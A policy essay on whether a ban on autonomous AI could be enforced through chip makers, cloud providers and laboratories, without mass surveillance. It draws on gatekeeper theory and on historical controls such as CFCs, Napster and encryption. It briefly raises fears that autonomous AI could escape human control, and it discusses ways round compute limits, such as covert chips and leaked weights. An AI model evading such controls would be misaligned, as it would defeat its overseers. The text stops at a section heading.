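# Enforcing a ban on autonomous AI through chips, cloud providers and laboratories instead of mass surveillance

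## What would a ban on autonomous AI have to stop, and why might it need mass surveillance?

Autonomous AI means an AI system that pursues goals over many steps, using tools, with little human direction. For example, a person asks the system to find and fix bugs in a company's software, and it plans the work, runs programs, reads the results and continues for hours without further instructions. Some researchers and campaigners think that sufficiently capable autonomous systems could escape human control or give a few people extreme power over everyone else, and they want governments to ban these systems temporarily or permanently.

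The idea of a ban grew out of calls for a pause. In 2023 thousands of people signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from technology, asking laboratories to halt their largest AI experiments for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) summarised a written debate held that autumn among people who all thought AI dangerous but disagreed about whether a pause was possible or desirable. The debate resumed in 2026 over *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for the United States and China to slow AI development together by tracking AI chips. Several critics called the chip rules a "global panopticon", and *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (Alexander, 2026) responded to them.

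The charge reflects a general worry that a ban would favour states that already watch their whole populations, if only such states could enforce it. This worry applies much more to some versions of a ban than to others.

### The basic terms

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights or parameters. Training creates the model by adjusting the weights repeatedly until the outputs improve. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a question. Both use compute, or computing power, which engineers measure in chips or in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. The common unit for chips is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100. This AI chip costs about $40,000 and performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second.

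A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. Some developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can refuse a customer. Others publish open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify. A model by itself only produces outputs. It becomes an agent when software around it, called scaffolding, gives it tools and a memory and runs it in a loop.

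Mass surveillance means routinely monitoring a whole population without grounds to suspect particular people. Targeted inspection monitors only licensed firms and facilities in a regulated industry, as happens with dairies and drug factories. It works best at a chokepoint, which is a firm, product or facility that an activity cannot easily do without and that few parties control.

### Three acts a ban might forbid

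"Banning autonomous AI" could mean forbidding people to train a new frontier model, run a model at scale, or build an agent from an existing model. Far more people could do some of these things than others.

A ban could target training, in which a laboratory runs tens of thousands of AI chips for months to make a model more capable than its last one. Alexander describes the present race as one or two countries with about three big laboratories each, or three to six leading laboratories in all. Behind them are the makers of open-weight models, most of them Chinese technology companies, whose recent models cost over $100 million each to train. According to Alexander, people debating a pause in 2023 broadly agreed that a successful one would forbid training models above some level of compute, such as that of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Smaller models and novel uses of models would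 stay legal, perhaps under a regulator, so such a ban would still allow a great deal of autonomous AI.

Running a finished model at scale requires only the weights and the chips, not research staff or a training run. A company could, for example, rent a data centre and set ten thousand copies to work day and night as agents. How many actors could do this depends on what counts as scale. In *How to not build AGI*, Anthony Aguirre, who wants to prevent AI that matches or exceeds people across the board, proposes two hard limits: 10²⁷ FLOP on the total compute behind any model's output, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on the rate at which a system runs. The second limit is roughly 100,000 H100s running at full capacity, or $4 billion of hardware, which few organisations have. (The same chips would take nearly four months to reach the first limit.) Aguirre would also make developers report any model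 running above 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. That is about a thousand H100s, or $40 million of hardware, which a mid-sized company or a minor government agency could afford, especially if it rented the chips.

A programmer can easily assemble an agent by downloading an open-weight model, or buying access to a closed one, and writing a short program around it. The program gives the model a goal and a list of tools, carries out the command the model returns, feeds back the result, and repeats until the task is done or the budget is spent. A student might use such an agent to sort her email and book her travel, while a criminal might use the same program to attack other people's servers. At least the millions of people who write software could build one. None of them would have to train a model, and most would need only the computer they already have.

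A government that perfectly enforced a ban on new training would still have to deal with every model already in circulation and every agent that people could build from those models.

### The surveillance argument

Set out in premises, the argument that a ban would need mass surveillance runs like this:

1. A ban must stop small actors as well as large ones, because small actors can do the forbidden thing.
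2. Small actors look like everybody else until they act, so finding them means monitoring everybody.
3. Authoritarian states already monitor their populations and face fewer legal limits when they do.
4. Authoritarian states would therefore enforce the ban better, and democracies would come under pressure to copy them.

The conclusion, called the authoritarian enforcement advantage, is that authoritarian states could enforce an AI ban at home better than democracies could. The premises come from different writers, and none of the writers below combines them into this argument.

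The best-known argument that dangerous small actors could make universal monitoring necessary is Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, imagines that nuclear weapons had turned out to be easy to make from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. In any large population, a few people would want to destroy a city out of hatred, delusion or curiosity. Deterrence would not stop them, the materials would be widely available, and the method would become known. That leaves what he calls preventive policing, in which the state watches its citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. As an example, he describes a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone must wear. Software screens the recordings in real time and passes suspicious ones to human officers. He estimated that the system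 would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output.

Bostrom was writing about cheap weapons, above all biological ones, and he offered no overall verdict on whether mass surveillance would be worth its dangers. In his summary, he calls for it against any discovery that suddenly puts mass destruction within the reach of individuals, though a commenter under *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says he called it necessary only for an engineered pandemic that a single person could start. Still, his paper supports the argument about AI less than people who cite it may suppose. He mentions AI in passing, giving a race to build superintelligence as an example of another class of danger, in which a handful of powerful actors have strong incentives to do something reckless. For that class he finds it "less clear how domestic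 surveillance could help" and looks to agreements between states instead.

Matthew Barnett extends the argument to AI in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), which argues against a pause that delays advanced AI by more than ten years and has no fixed end. By advanced AI he means systems that can cheaply do nearly all human intellectual work. One published estimate of the brain's computing power implies that about 10²⁴ FLOP should eventually be enough to train a human-level system, and that much compute cost around $1 million in 2023. The price of computation has halved every two to three years since 1945. If an international ban on hardware made chips eleven times as expensive, three and a half halvings would bring the price back to where it started in seven to ten years. Better algorithms would offset the increase sooner. Barnett cites an estimate that the compute needed for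 a given result in computer vision halved about every nine months, a pace that would cancel the elevenfold increase in under three years. Algorithmic ideas also come from small experiments and published papers, so a state that wanted to stop them would have to police what people now regard as free speech. Once someone has trained a human-level system, copies might run on consumer devices, since the human brain runs on 12 watts.

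Barnett concludes that a global police state is plausibly the only way to maintain a pause for more than a few decades, though he says he is uncertain. The conclusion depends on how long the pause lasts. His cost curves imply that training would remain expensive over five years, and he takes no firm position against a short pause.

Alexander's 2023 summary quotes Nora Belrose, another opponent of a pause in the same debate, as predicting that illegal laboratories would appear inside the countries that paused and would train remotely on hardware abroad. Enforcement would also get harder every year as hardware became cheaper and smaller. She thought that most treaties of this kind fail and that a successful one would involve some degree of global tyranny. David Manheim, who favours regulation, replied that most such treaties do some good without fully meeting their aims, and that none has yet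 led to tyranny.

The premises about authoritarian states have less support. Two articles describe these states' advantages, but they are about who develops AI faster, which is no evidence of who could better suppress it. The Strategist's *Authoritarian countries’ AI advantage* describes how such countries rely on domestic surveillance, including facial recognition, and The National Interest's *AI Favors Autocracy, But Democracies Can Still Fight Back* says autocracies have an absolute advantage in data because they lack human rights protections. A government that benefits from AI-driven surveillance also has a reason to cheat on a ban. Surveillance has limits too. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* points to the covid protests in China, which the regime could not suppress without serious consequences and which came just before a sweeping retreat from its restrictions.

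Bostrom again comes closest to describing the pressure on democracies. He writes that if one malicious person could kill billions, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community", much like a failed state that shelters pirates, and other states would have grounds for complaint.

Democracies might not give in to such pressure. Alexander in 2023 thought it silly to worry about world dictatorship here, because treaties usually fail when nobody signs them or they don't work. He expected people who dislike AI enough to support a ban to stop supporting it once it affected their laptops and gaming machines. A commenter under Barnett's essay similarly objected that states would almost certainly drop the pause before they accepted totalitarianism. Barnett answered that about 26% of the world's population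 already lives under closed autocracy, so nobody should treat the outcome as fanciful. But the prevalence of such regimes isn't evidence that a democracy would become one for the sake of an AI treaty, and on this point Alexander and the commenter seem to be right. Their objection still offers little comfort to supporters of a ban, because it means democracies would stay democratic by abandoning the ban.

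### The chokepoint reply

The other answer is that enforcement need not touch the public at all. It too can be set out in premises:

1. The forbidden act requires a large amount of specialised compute.
2. That compute passes through a few manufacturers and sits with a few owners, in facilities that inspectors can visit.
3. Democracies already license and inspect industries of this shape without monitoring the population.
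4. A democracy can therefore enforce the ban by targeted inspection, and an authoritarian state's habit of watching everyone gives it no special advantage.

Aguirre argues that the only known way to make powerful general AI is through enormous computations, and that large amounts of compute are, like enriched uranium, scarce, expensive and hard to produce. Software is harder to control because anyone can copy it for free, send it across borders and alter it. He anticipates the objection that global limits would need "intrusive, privacy-shattering surveillance" and answers that the supply chain is so narrow that checking compliance would involve only a handful of large companies. Governments would set the limit in law, and the chips could help enforce it, for instance by reporting their location or blocking connections to chips that are not on an approved list. Oversight could be limited to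 measuring usage, without access to anyone's data or models.

Alexander supports his premise about democratic precedent with the way the United States regulates controlled substances, which include potentially addictive medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. The factories that make these medicines and the pharmacies that buy them must register with the government and submit to inspection, and the pharmacies must also show that they are secure against theft. Plan A would treat AI chips similarly. Chip factories, the companies that buy from them and the data centres that house the chips would all register and accept inspectors, and buyers would need permission to resell. Alexander thinks chip factories would be easier to regulate than Xanax factories because there are fewer of them and they belong to bigger companies.

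He admits that the drug rules cause trouble. They have hardly raised the price of Xanax, which costs $14 a month, but doctors fill in forms and argue with pharmacists, and patients miss prescriptions and sit through shortages. He claims that the burden stays inside the industry. He guesses that the rules for chips would move the business from around the 50th percentile of American industries, ranked by how annoying regulation makes them, to around the 95th. This estimate combines his own guess (40th to 75th) with those of a chip expert (20th to 95th) and an AI model (60th to 97th). The guesses vary so widely that we can conclude little more from them than that regulation would be a lot stricter but still within the normal range.

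The comparison with drug control works well for factories but less well further down the supply chain. When a pharmacy sells a controlled drug, it enters the sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult, so the drug regime does keep records on individuals. An AI regime that copied this feature would record who uses a data centre and perhaps for what, which would strengthen the charge that chip rules are themselves surveillance. Leaks would also be harder to contain, because a thief can copy a model's weights and share them worldwide, which isn't possible with a stolen box of pills.

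Alexander's essay also discusses the prohibition of cocaine, which he notes brought no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches and airport sniffer dogs, along with cartels abroad. The same government regulates Xanax under the same constitution. Much of the difference is in the supply, since a few registered companies make Xanax, while cocaine comes from dispersed, unlicensed producers. Whether a ban would need mass surveillance depends largely on which of these the supply chain for autonomous AI more closely resembles.

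### How far the reply reaches

The reply rejects the first two premises of the surveillance argument as they apply to frontier training. It argues that small actors can't train frontier models and that the large actors who can are easy to find. Alexander notes that the largest successful training run spread over scattered sites has reached about 0.1% of frontier scale, and that it used proper AI chips. He also cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model on ordinary devices would require linking 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world, which not even the Chinese government could do in secret. The remaining danger is covert compute, meaning AI chips that the regime doesn't know about, and inspectors would look for those in warehouses and sales ledgers before they considered searching homes.

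This denial may stop being true as training takes less compute. Barnett thinks 10²⁴ FLOP may one day suffice for human-level AI. That is a thousandth of Aguirre's limit on total compute and a tenth of the level at which developers would have to report. If Barnett is right, the most important training runs would eventually fall below both thresholds. Aguirre accepts that the limits will become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and that better algorithms may force governments to tighten them or make them irrelevant. Alexander, in 2023, also saw no easy way to enforce a pause once people can train an AI on a laptop. They disagree with Barnett mostly about how long the ban has to last, and whether a ban of a few decades, or a few years, would be worth having.

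It is less clear whether the reply works for running a model at scale. A fleet of a hundred thousand chips is as visible as a training run and belongs to the same sort of company. A thousand chips are easier to overlook, and a cloud provider that rents them out may not know what its customer is running. Aguirre's speed limit applies to each connected system, so it doesn't restrict the total number of separate agents that many customers can run side by side, each slow enough to be legal. The answer depends on how much data-centre owners can see of their customers' work and how small a fleet the ban has to stop.

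The reply depends on hardware being scarce, so it is weaker for assembled agents, which take little hardware to assemble. Aguirre calls compute limits a blunt tool that would probably not prevent dangerous general AI unless governments set them quite low, and he turns to legal liability for systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. Plan A would forbid training new open-weight models after 2030, but according to Alexander it would not try to find the ones people already have. This keeps inspectors out of private homes, but it also means that agents built on those models would continue to operate.

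Bostrom writes that restricting access to materials works very well against some threats but is useless once the ingredients are everywhere. For biotechnology, he suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. Those companies would then be a chokepoint. Frontier chips are still hard to obtain, like uranium, while downloaded weights and a few pages of code are much closer to common materials like glass and batteries.

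He adds that total surveillance is necessary only when a single violation could be catastrophic, a point both sides of the AI debate tend to skip. Where damage builds up from many small contributions, as with carbon emissions, the state can punish offenders afterwards and tolerate a few who escape. A ban meant to keep millions of unsupervised agents out of the economy could therefore work even if many hobbyists broke it. But if one agent on one home computer could do irreparable harm, the ban would have to stop small actors too, and inspecting factories would not find them.

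## What makes a chokepoint usable, and do chips, clouds and laboratories qualify?

A government that orders chip makers or cloud companies to stop others from building dangerous AI is using those companies as gatekeepers. In law, a gatekeeper is someone who can prevent another person's wrongdoing, such as an accountant who refuses to sign a client's false accounts. Laidlaw (2010), in *A framework for identifying Internet information gatekeepers*, traces the term to Kurt Lewin, who used it in 1947 for the wife or mother who decided which foods reached the dinner table. Laidlaw explains that governments turn to gatekeepers when they have better information, more resources or more authority than the state.

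The approach works for prescription drugs, but other government attempts at it have failed. Theories from law, international relations and AI policy research help to explain the difference.

### When to make a third party responsible

Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when the law should penalise people who could have prevented misconduct but did not commit it. He set four conditions, which Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, later applied to the internet:

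1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers deters it.
2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to prevent it.
3. The gatekeeper can and will prevent it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and whoever else they could turn to.
4. The law can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Reliability is often the hardest of these to achieve. An honest accountant who turns away a fraudster achieves little if the fraudster can easily hire a less honest one. Kraakman also considered the harm to innocent people, since a gatekeeper who must suspect every client will treat all of them worse.

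He distinguished three roles, which differ greatly in how much the gatekeeper has to know. A whistleblower reports misconduct to the authorities. A bouncer turns people away based on a simple test, as when a chip seller refuses a buyer on a government list. A chaperone has a long, close relationship with a client and monitors their conduct. A cloud provider would have to be a chaperone if the law required it to judge whether a customer's program was a forbidden agent or an ordinary business application.

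*The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that gatekeeper rules are difficult if not impossible to justify to wary policymakers, because supporters must show that adding gatekeepers deters wrongdoing more cheaply than punishing the people and companies responsible. This objection has some force for frontier training, because a government can find a large laboratory and fine it directly, so chip makers and cloud providers would serve mainly as a second line of defence. The objection is weaker where the wrongdoers are numerous, anonymous or abroad. Zittrain observes that the internet let individuals do substantial harm at a distance without being readily identified, which is why regulators turned to the companies that carried and hosted their material.

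### Hubs and the states that control them

Kraakman wrote about lawyers and accountants, who usually work under the same government as their clients, but the AI supply chain runs through several countries. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) explain how a state can use such a network against people outside its borders. Networks that carry money, data or goods tend to grow unequally, because newcomers gain most by connecting to the hubs that everyone else already uses. Companies build these hubs for profit and efficiency, but a state with authority over a hub has power over everyone who depends on it.

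Farrell and Newman divide this power into two effects. The panopticon effect is the ability to gather information from what passes through the hub, and the chokepoint effect is the ability to stop others from using the hub. Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange international transfers. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the United States used SWIFT data after the attacks of 11 September 2001 to target organisations that funded terrorist groups. In 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks.

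To use a hub in these ways, a state needs physical or legal jurisdiction over it and domestic institutions that allow the state to give the necessary orders. The United States had both for SWIFT, provided that its European allies agreed. For the internet, it could make American companies hand over information without any ally's agreement, but it had no institutions for ordering those companies to cut other countries off. Farrell and Newman add that new powers often meet resistance at home, because people fear that their own government will use those powers against them.

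Critics of chip controls use the word "panopticon" for general surveillance, while Farrell and Newman mean only the information that a hub already handles. Their distinction between using a hub to gather information and using it to deny access still helps in judging the critics' complaint. A government can stop a company from buying 50,000 chips while knowing very little about anyone. But before a cloud provider can cut off one customer, somebody must look at that customer.

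### Why compute is easier to control than ideas

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the most detailed case that AI has a suitable chokepoint. The paper has nineteen authors, from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, who disagree about which controls would be desirable. They claim that compute has four useful properties.

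Compute is detectable because large-scale AI needs large buildings. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its owner needs permits and a supply of power. Only about 140 data centres worldwide exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. But an owner could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Finding one also doesn't reveal what it is running, and most data centres do a lot of work unrelated to AI.

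Compute is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Two people can't use the same computing capacity at once, whereas any number can use copies of the same algorithm. Compute is quantifiable because officials can count chips and look up how many operations a second each performs. Researchers' talent is much harder to measure, and a free country can't restrict it in the same way. The supply chain for compute is also concentrated, since a few companies dominate several steps and new ones would need years to enter.

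Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties and give no "high" ratings to data, algorithms or talent. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and they apply to industrial-scale compute. They recommend leaving small amounts of compute alone and say that regulating every use of an AI model would be neither feasible nor desirable.

### A short test

Taken together, these theories suggest four questions about any proposed chokepoint:

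1. Does the forbidden act require it, so that people who are turned away have nowhere else to go?
2. Does the government have authority over the few parties that control it, and laws under which to give them orders?
3. Can those parties recognise the forbidden use at a reasonable cost to themselves and their honest customers?
4. Does a refusal last, or does one leak put the thing permanently within everyone's reach?

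The gatekeepers must also be willing to cooperate. Governments can sometimes use fines to make them willing, but cooperation comes more easily when gatekeepers lose little by turning away prohibited business.

### Two controls that largely worked

By the late twentieth century, colour copiers were good enough to tempt amateurs into copying money. Many banknotes now carry a pattern of small rings, and copiers that detect the pattern will not copy the note. Markus Kuhn, a computer scientist at Cambridge, identified the rings in 2002. A group of central banks also supplies a separate, secret detector to companies that make printers and image software. Adobe built one into Photoshop in 2003, and since then the program has not opened scans of many banknotes.

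This arrangement does well on most of the test. An amateur counterfeiter needs a good copier or printer, which fairly few companies make. Those companies lose almost nothing by cooperating, because hardly any honest customer wants to copy money. The detector only has to recognise a known design inside the machine, so nobody has to learn who is copying or what else they copy. The arrangement is weaker on alternatives, because free image editors such as GIMP have no detector and professional counterfeiters can use printing presses. Central banks have published little evidence of how many forgeries the system prevents, so the claim that it worked rests mostly on how rarely an ordinary office machine produces a usable note.

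Many colour laser printers also make their pages traceable by adding a grid of nearly invisible yellow dots to each one. In 2005 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, decoded the dots from one Xerox model and found that they recorded the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. Copiers didn't need any of this information to refuse a banknote, so adding the tracking was a separate decision.

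The phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, was a much larger undertaking. These chemicals were common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam until scientists found that they were destroying the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet radiation. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to reduce production and then to end it. Five companies made all the CFCs produced in the United States, and one of them, DuPont, made about a quarter of the world's supply. The Environmental Protection Agency gave each producer and importer a yearly allowance, which it then reduced. Rich countries ended nearly all production by 1996 and poorer countries by 2010.

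Governments did not have to inspect the hundreds of millions of homes with refrigerators, because people kept their old machines until they wore out and new ones contained a different gas. DuPont and its competitors could sell the replacement gases, so losing one product did not threaten their business. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that did not join, to deal with producers outside any one government's jurisdiction.

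Some people evaded the ban on CFCs, though not enough to defeat it. A black market developed in the 1990s. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned gas had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. They detected the cheating in air samples taken far from the factories. AI inspectors have no equally direct way to measure how much illegal computing is happening worldwide.

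### Two controls that largely failed

Before the internet, large-scale music pirates had to invest in copying and distribution, which made them easier to find. When people began to post music files on web pages, record companies could still ask the web hosts to remove them. According to Zittrain, this led to at least a stalemate between the record companies and the pirates.

Napster, founded in 1999, let users copy songs directly from one another's computers. They found the songs through Napster's central server, which kept track of who had what. Napster had more than 80 million registered users at its height in February 2001, but the central server made it easy to sue. The record industry won an injunction, and an appeals court upheld the core of it.

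By then programmers had written replacements, many of which needed no central server. The record and film companies sued again, and in 2005 they won in the Supreme Court against one of the replacements, Grokster. Zittrain judges that this victory had no practical effect on the distribution or use of such software. People had needed Napster's server only because they didn't yet have a good alternative. They already had the home computers, internet connections and music files that made up the rest of the system.

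Illegal copies were also hard to recognize. Whether copying a song is illegal depends on who owns the rights and what they have permitted, and a computer can't determine either from the file. Copy shops had a similar problem. The Kinko's chain lost a case over course packs that its staff had copied, but American law did not require it to watch customers at self-service machines. Zittrain approves of this limit because shops would otherwise have charged everyone more to cover the monitoring or closed the service. So a copier can be a good gatekeeper against forged banknotes but a bad one against copyright infringement, even though the machine and its few makers are the same in both cases.

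He also predicted that regulators who lost their points of control in the network would turn to software developers. They would ask for programs that could be recalled or altered after installation, or even programs that disabled other software on the user's computer. This is a serious risk for AI too, because if a chokepoint fails and the government still wants to enforce its ban, the remaining places to enforce it are closer to the user and more intrusive.

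Controls on encryption failed in a slightly different way. Sastry and colleagues cite the American government's failure in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, as an example of how hard algorithms are to govern. The government kept trying through export law. Until 1996 it classed strong encryption software as a munition, so companies needed a licence to send it abroad, and American browser makers shipped weakened versions to foreign customers.

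In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for about three years before dropping the case in 1996. Meanwhile, MIT Press published the program's source code as a book, which readers could lawfully take out of the country and scan. The government removed most of its restrictions on exporting encryption in 2000.

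The export controls probably delayed strong encryption in ordinary products, because American companies largely obeyed them. But mathematicians had published the methods, foreign programmers could write their own versions, and officials could not retrieve a program once it was online. The weakened versions were still a security risk in 2015, when researchers showed that attackers could trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

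### What separated the cases

The difference between physical goods and information explains why governments could control CFCs but not encryption. It doesn't explain Photoshop's banknote detector, which is software and has lasted for more than twenty years. Three other differences seem to matter more.

Whether a chokepoint worked depended partly on whether people who were turned away had an easy alternative. Napster users could install another program in minutes, but a company couldn't make CFCs in a garage. It also mattered whether the gatekeeper could recognise the forbidden thing without knowing much about the customer. That is easy with banknotes and tanks of CFCs but hard with infringing songs. The third factor was how much honest people lost. Refrigerators still worked with other gases, and few people mind that they can't photocopy money. But tens of millions of people wanted free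 music, and companies that traded online wanted encryption that worked.

Four cases, chosen because they contrast, can't show how much each difference contributed, but they do give a reason to treat the three kinds of AI ban differently. A limit on new frontier training would leave customers with all the existing models, much as the Montreal Protocol left households with working refrigerators. A ban on agents would take away a product that many people use and have no close substitute for, so more of them would look for a way around it.

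### Who controls each layer of AI

Six layers of the AI supply chain might serve as chokepoints. The most advanced chips depend on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print very fine circuit patterns with light. Fabrication plants use these machines to make chips that other companies have usually designed. High-bandwidth memory, stacked close to the processor, supplies data fast enough to avoid delaying it. Cloud and technology companies buy the finished chips, and laboratories use them to train and run models.

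| Layer | Main companies | Main jurisdiction | China's own suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | No commercial supplier; plants use older types of machine |
| Advanced fabrication | TSMC, Samsung | Taiwan, South Korea | SMIC |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States | CXMT, a late entrant |
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon | United States | Huawei, Alibaba |
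| Ownership of AI compute | Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Oracle | United States, plus the country where each data centre stands | Chinese technology and cloud companies |
| Frontier laboratories | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | United States | DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and others |

The chip supply chain has the fewest suppliers in its early stages. ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. TSMC, which makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, depends on these machines. Sastry and colleagues estimate that TSMC had about 90% of the 2020 market for contract manufacturing at 10 nanometres and below, and Samsung had the other 10%. That market included the most advanced chips of the time, and the shares will have changed since. Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory.

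Chip design is less concentrated than Nvidia's market share suggests. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of data-centre graphics processors above 90%, citing figures from 2021 to 2023, but that market excludes the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google holds around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's share comes from its own chips, called TPUs. Google's TPUs therefore make up almost a fifth of all the AI compute sold in that period. A rule that applied only to Nvidia would miss them, but TSMC manufactures chips for both companies, so a rule that applied to TSMC would cover both.

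Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate relies on company disclosures and outside analysts, and the data don't capture every owner. They also omit chips smuggled into China, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Nvidia's disclosures also suggest that ownership is concentrated. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that the company's top four or five customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026.

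A 71% share may be too small for a chokepoint. For every million H100-equivalents in the world, 290,000 belong to somebody other than those five companies, nearly three times the 100,000 or so that Aguirre would allow in any one system. A ban would therefore have to cover the smaller cloud companies and private owners too. Licensing them all would be practical, because there are far fewer of them than there are pharmacies.

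The number of laboratories near the frontier depends on how "near" is defined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute of five top developers. Sastry and colleagues counted tens of organisations in 2024, and Alexander counted three to six. Even tens of laboratories are few enough to inspect regularly. But licensing only the laboratories would leave a lot of hardware unsupervised. Epoch AI judged in May 2026 that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to other users.

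### How the layers do on the test

For frontier training, the answer to the necessity question is yes, because almost all of the chips it needs pass through the companies in the table. The layers differ more on the other three questions.

Makers of chips and chipmaking machines are good at simple refusals. ASML can decline to sell to a company, but it can't tell whether a customer will use a machine to make AI chips or phone chips. TSMC can see the design it is manufacturing and measure its performance. Neither company controls what happens to a chip after delivery. Because chips work for years, a refusal at the factory would limit future computing without affecting chips already delivered, which only the companies that hold them can switch off.

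Those owners have the most immediate control, but it is harder for them to recognize forbidden work. A provider can easily see that a customer has rented 20,000 chips, but it needs more information to tell whether the customer is training a forbidden model, running a permitted one or simulating the weather. The difficulty depends partly on the ban's wording. A limit on the number of connected chips is like the banknote pattern, in that the provider can check it without understanding the work, whereas a ban on "autonomous" software would require the provider to interpret what the customer is doing, as with copyright.

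Gatekeepers' willingness to enforce a ban is a bigger problem than gatekeeper theory suggests. Laidlaw notes that gatekeepers usually don't benefit from the misconduct they are supposed to prevent, but in AI most of them do. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent the vast majority of their compute, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. To enforce a ban, these providers would have to refuse some of their biggest customers. Google also designs chips, owns more compute than any other company and trains its own frontier models, so it would have to police itself at several layers. A government would therefore need its own inspectors and heavy penalties, and couldn't rely on the good sense of cloud companies the way central banks have relied on that of copier makers.

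Whether a democracy has the jurisdiction it needs depends on its goal. To enforce a ban at home, the United States has authority over its laboratories, its cloud companies and the chips inside its borders. Other democracies can regulate the data centres on their own territory. To stop a foreign country from building up its own supply of chips, the United States needs the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea to cooperate, or must put pressure on them. Farrell and Newman's point about SWIFT, that a chokepoint shared between allies works only while they agree, applies here too.

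Jurisdiction also does little without suitable laws. In October 2023 an executive order by President Biden required companies to report the location and total computing power of very large clusters. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The industry remained concentrated and American, but the government had given up one way of finding out what clusters companies had.

### What China supplies for itself

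China is the main gap in any plan that relies on Western suppliers. SMIC, its leading chip manufacturer, can't buy EUV machines and makes advanced chips with an older kind of lithography. Sastry and colleagues note that such substitutes may be possible, though significantly less efficient. Huawei designs the Ascend series, the best-known Chinese AI chips.

Figures for Huawei's output are uncertain and come from people with an interest in them. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of American export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He was defending controls meant to keep that number low. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading Ascend chips in 2026. Both numbers are small compared with what American companies buy, but even the lower one could be enough to reach a ban's thresholds.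 If each of 200,000 chips had half the power of an H100, together they would reach Aguirre's limit for a single system.

Chinese laboratories have begun to use this hardware for important models. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* (Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) examined the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Among developers who disclosed their training hardware, Nvidia dominated in both China and the United States, but Chinese developers increasingly used domestic chips as well. The study found no sign of the training hardware for more than 40% of the models, so the share trained on Chinese chips is uncertain. According to reports collected in the study, DeepSeek trained its V3 model entirely on Nvidia chips, but trained V4 on both Nvidia and Huawei chips and now runs it for customers on Huawei's Ascend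 950. The study also finds that the performance of American chips is still improving faster than that of Chinese chips.

Western suppliers can therefore slow China down but can't enforce a worldwide ban there without Beijing's consent. If Beijing did consent, it could enforce the ban through SMIC, Huawei and the large Chinese cloud companies. These are as easy to locate as their American counterparts, and Chinese inspectors could visit them without watching the rest of the population.

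### Finished models and agents

Sastry and colleagues also rate trained models, which look much less usable as a chokepoint than hardware. They score the supply chain as highly concentrated, because few organisations can produce a leading model, but they rate detectability and quantifiability "low" and excludability only "medium". They estimate that one copy of a large model may need only a few dozen chips to run. A regulator would therefore struggle to find the computers running a model once its weights had been leaked or published.

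A laboratory that keeps its weights private can disconnect anyone who builds a forbidden agent on its model. But if a comparable model is free to download, the customer can build the agent on that instead, just as Napster's users could move to other file-sharing services. The ban is then in much the same position as the export rules on encryption after PGP had made strong encryption freely available online.

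## How would controls on chips work, and how well have such controls held?

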